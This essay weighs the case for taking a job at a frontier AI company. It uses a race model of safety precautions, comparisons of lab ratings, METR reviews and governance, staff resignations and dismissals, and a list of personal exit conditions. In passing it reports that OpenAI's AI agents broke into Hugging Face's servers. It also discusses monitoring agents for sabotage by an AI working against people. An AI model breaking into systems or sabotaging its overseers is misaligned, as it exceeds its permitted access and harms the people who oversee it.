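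Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the best team leads the second by L. If the leader takes precautions p, the second team can win only by cutting its own precautions below p − L. Its prospects are then worth at most p − L. If it lets the leader win, they are worth p × (1 − e). The leader can add precautions until these are equal:

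p − L = p × (1 − e), which gives p = L / e

With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows precautions of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.3 lowers it to 40%, and a lead of 0.5 or more reduces it to zero.

The number of teams matters too, and so does what they know. The formulas in the paper give these results if each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1:

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
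|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), nobody knows any team's skill | 50% | 80% |
| High enmity, everybody knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), nobody knows | 0% | 60% |
| Lower enmity, everybody knows | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. This weighs against Benton's proposal that companies disclose how fast their models are improving. But companies need this information to check that others are keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

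These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that there is one decisive winner and that precautions always slow development. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny that safety and capability inherently conflict, arguing that their more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. If they are right, competition does less damage than the model implies.

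The model also supports the careful-leader argument less than it seems to. None of its teams is careful by nature, and the leader takes precautions only because its lead allows it to. So the model supports helping whoever is ahead. The second team's enmity (e) limits how careful the leader can be, so a careful company in second place could make the leader safer by caring less about winning, while hiring people to catch up would make the leader less safe.

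### When help widens the lead

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on who is ahead. Suppose a catastrophe is one percentage point less likely if the more careful of two companies gets there first. The companies are nearly level, and the final gap between them has a standard deviation of 90 days. One more day of progress by the careful company then raises its chance of getting there first by about 0.44 percentage points, which lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 44 in a million. Suppose also that a one-year lead would let either company take precautions that cut the risk by five percentage points. Each day of lead then lowers the risk by about 137 in a million.

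| Effect of one day's progress on the chance of catastrophe, per million | Careful company ahead | Careful company behind | Ahead, but the rival copies the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful company is more likely to win | −44 | −44 | 0 |
| The leader's margin grows or shrinks | −137 | +137 | 0 |
| The frontier moves forward a day | +27 | 0 | +27 |
| Total | −154 | +93 | +27 |

The benefit in the first case depends on the company using its lead to be cautious. If it uses the extra day to build a stronger model instead, the 137 disappears and the benefit falls to 17. If it is also no more careful than its rival, only the harm of 27 is left.

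In late 2026, a worker can't be confident of being in the first case. OpenAI matched Mythos's attack skills within about two weeks, and Nolan reports that in late August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than its best public one. With leads this short, a company that is ahead when someone joins may be behind a year later.

### Judging companies by the same tests

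80,000 Hours points out that the leading companies all face the same commercial pressure, which pushes them to behave more alike. A candidate should therefore doubt claims that one is far safer than the others, and ask what each has given up for safety. Such sacrifices include delaying a training run, letting outsiders publish bad news and giving up control. A statement of concern requires very little sacrifice, and may even help with recruitment.

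Independent ratings are a starting point for judging how careful an employer is. In August 2024, 80,000 Hours reported that the website AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic first on avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta far behind. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. Both ratings depend heavily on what companies publish and predate the events of 2026.

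Outside access is harder to fake. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot to assess the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI later brought in METR to investigate how its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic has had METR review several of the risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

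Those reviews are mixed. METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

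The August report led to a dispute about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, a warning level for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra explains that the company reaches this level if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public report with the private version that METR read. In the public report, Anthropic put the speedup below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

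METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the warning level. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic had also changed the threshold that summer. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the rules on automated research and on new biological and chemical weapons, and to how the company reviews its reports. An update can make a rule clearer or weaker, and a rule is worth little if a company loosens it just before it would apply. Candidates should therefore compare the old and new wording at any company they are considering.

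METR's independence has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed another part of the August report, but it made no redactions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the later study of research speed but used free access to Anthropic's models. Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR shares a building with some AI company staff, has social ties to others and has too few people, and because Anthropic can withdraw its access. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR is an example of these close ties, although it also gives METR someone who knows how such a company works. METR has still published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, so its reviews are much better evidence than the company's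 own assurances.

Control of the company matters because leaders can change their minds. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas…* (October 2026) reports that a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, while the founders control most of the votes on nearly everything else. The Trust may also request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that it had not done so for the August report. OpenAI spent much of 2024 and 2025 trying to free its business from direct control by its nonprofit, but under the arrangement it reached in October 2025, the nonprofit still appoints the board. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to large public companies whose founders hold most of the votes.

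| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch, 2024 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | Far behind |
| *AI Safety Index*, December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Took part | Took part | Took part (as Google) | Took part |
| Other METR work in 2026 | Reviews of risk reports; 11 weeks on site | Investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | – | – |
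| Who chooses the board | Mostly a trust | A nonprofit | Alphabet's shareholders | Meta's shareholders |

A dash marks missing evidence and doesn't mean the company did worse. Openness can also make a company look bad. Anthropic's August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on some of its traffic for 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious item in the report. A company that published less could have had the same failure without anyone outside knowing.

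On this evidence, Anthropic has accepted more outside scrutiny than its competitors, but that doesn't show how it would behave if caution meant losing the race. Benton thinks that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still not be good enough. A sales job at Anthropic does little good except through the company's success, so someone considering one needs the company to be good enough.

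### A few people on the inside

Safety staff could do some good even at a careless employer. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, considers a company that mostly ignores the danger that its AI will work against people, but where about ten employees take it seriously. They have little compute and can't do anything that slows products down or annoys their colleagues. They could still add safeguards that fit these limits, such as monitoring AI agents for sabotage, and collect evidence of bad behaviour by the AI that might persuade others. Researchers outside the company could prepare methods that are easy for these employees to adopt.

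If ten such people together lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, each would account for a reduction of 100 in a million, about 30 times the harm of a three-hour speedup. The numbers are invented, but they show why a safety researcher may do more good at a careless company, where nobody else would do the work, even though the same company would be the worst choice for a salesperson.

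The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related case when he left a large charitable funder for Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape the character of its Claude models. In his essay on the move, he writes that he doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't be building it under current conditions. He joined anyway because he thought this particular job could do good. His argument depends on the job, so it doesn't apply to everyone at Anthropic.

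Influence over the company's wider decisions is less reliable. 80,000 Hours thinks criticism carries more weight when it comes from someone who is very good at their job, and that people who argue badly for caution can make the case for it less convincing. Employees who want the company to listen to their criticism therefore have a reason to work hard at what worries them.

Staff can have a lot of power when they act together, but they don't always use it to push for caution. OpenAI's employees helped bring Sam Altman back in 2023 by threatening to leave. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. Nolan suggests that growing concern among staff was part of why OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training, although both companies were also investigating serious incidents.

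Even a successful letter may not offset how much its signatories' work speeds up AI. If the letter delayed the whole frontier by a week, each of the 1,300 signatories' share of the delay would be about eight minutes. If each of them speeds up the frontier by three hours a year, the letter would have to delay it by more than five months to cancel one year of their work. This comparison is unfair to signatories in safety jobs, who may already be doing a lot of good.

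### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Coxon posted that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon said people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported an audience of 100 million people for the posts.

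Two senior colleagues supported Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), even Dario Amodei, the chief executive, agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

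This is good evidence that some of Anthropic's staff can criticise it openly, but it is also evidence that shared concern can't be relied on to change what a company does. If the chief executive and senior safety staff are already worried, another worried engineer adds little, because the obstacle is competition. Amodei published his proposal for slowing development within days of the resignation, but Anthropic had already called for preparations for a slowdown in June, so Coxon may have affected only the proposal's timing.

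The resignation got attention partly because Coxon had helped build the models. That gives some support to the plan of joining an AI company in order to speak with authority later. But the plan requires years of work on capabilities first, and most resignations get far less attention.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

A few weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the first reports appeared on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said its investigation found that they mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 9 October, OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

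The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the stated reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face break-in, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in a letter that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals could discourage others from disagreeing openly.

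Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while trying to make AI safer. Without knowing what the three researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished dissent or enforced a reasonable rule. But the case does show how easily insiders can lose their influence. The three had the kind of role that advisers recommend, with direct links to outside evaluators, and lost it within weeks of METR's report on the break-in.

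Hubinger and Marks gave their opinions, while OpenAI accused its researchers of mishandling confidential information. Anthropic might have dismissed people for that too, so these two cases don't show that Anthropic tolerates critics and OpenAI doesn't.

### Skills, donations and pressure

Working at a frontier company can teach someone how the models work and where they fail, knowledge that Benton took to an evaluator. 80,000 Hours considers this experience some of the best preparation for a career in AI safety, but warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a company they oversee.

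Donations are easier to put into the estimate. Suppose a technical employee gives $1 million a year to safety work from salary and shares. To make up for a three-hour speedup, the money has to lower the chance of catastrophe by 3.4 in a million. At that rate, $2.9 billion in donations would lower it by one percentage point. Someone who leads a training run and brings the frontier forward by a week would have to give 56 times as much, or fund work that reduces the risk by far more per dollar. The estimate should include only what the donor will actually give, since shares can lose value and people who plan to donate later may change their minds.

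The same pay can distort an employee's judgement. Companies often reward people for staying, especially in the first few years, and 80,000 Hours says some employees stay longer than they think they should. The value of their shares also depends on the company's success, so concluding that the company is dangerous could cost them a lot of money. 80,000 Hours also expects some employees to take the risks less seriously after years among colleagues who are comfortable with them, though it doubts that most people will completely reverse their views.

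Some advisers have such ties too. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This is a reason to also consult people with no connection to either company, though it doesn't make 80,000 Hours' advice wrong.

Some employees have been less free to speak after leaving than they expected. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company or disclose that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply at every company, so a person who joins to warn the public may be unable to share the most important facts they learn.

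### Checks for someone who takes the job

An employee can prepare for these pressures by writing down, before the first day, what would make them leave. The dispute over Anthropic's threshold shows why the conditions should be specific. If experts can disagree about whether 1.97 counts as two, an employee with valuable shares can certainly talk themselves out of "I'll leave if the company becomes reckless". Better conditions might be:

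- The company releases or uses a model without a safeguard that its own policy requires.
- My manager moves me to work that mainly increases capabilities, and I can't move back within three months.
- My team goes six months without the compute or staff it was promised.
- The company ends outside evaluators' access, or weakens a safety rule shortly before it would apply.
- I can't name anything in the past year that my work made safer.

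The employee should review the list on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and avoid dates just before a bonus or a grant of shares. At least one reviewer should not depend on the company for income. The employee can't tell that reviewer confidential facts, but can say whether each condition has been met, and the reviewer can ask why a condition has changed since the last review. Anyone whose job includes talking to outside evaluators should get written permission for what they may share, since Korbak and OpenAI disagreed about that.

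Employees also have to be able to afford to leave. Someone who spends $8,000 a month and might need a year to find suitable work should keep about $96,000 in cash or in investments unrelated to AI. They should count shares they don't yet own as worth nothing, and have a lawyer read the contract's terms for leaving before they sign it.
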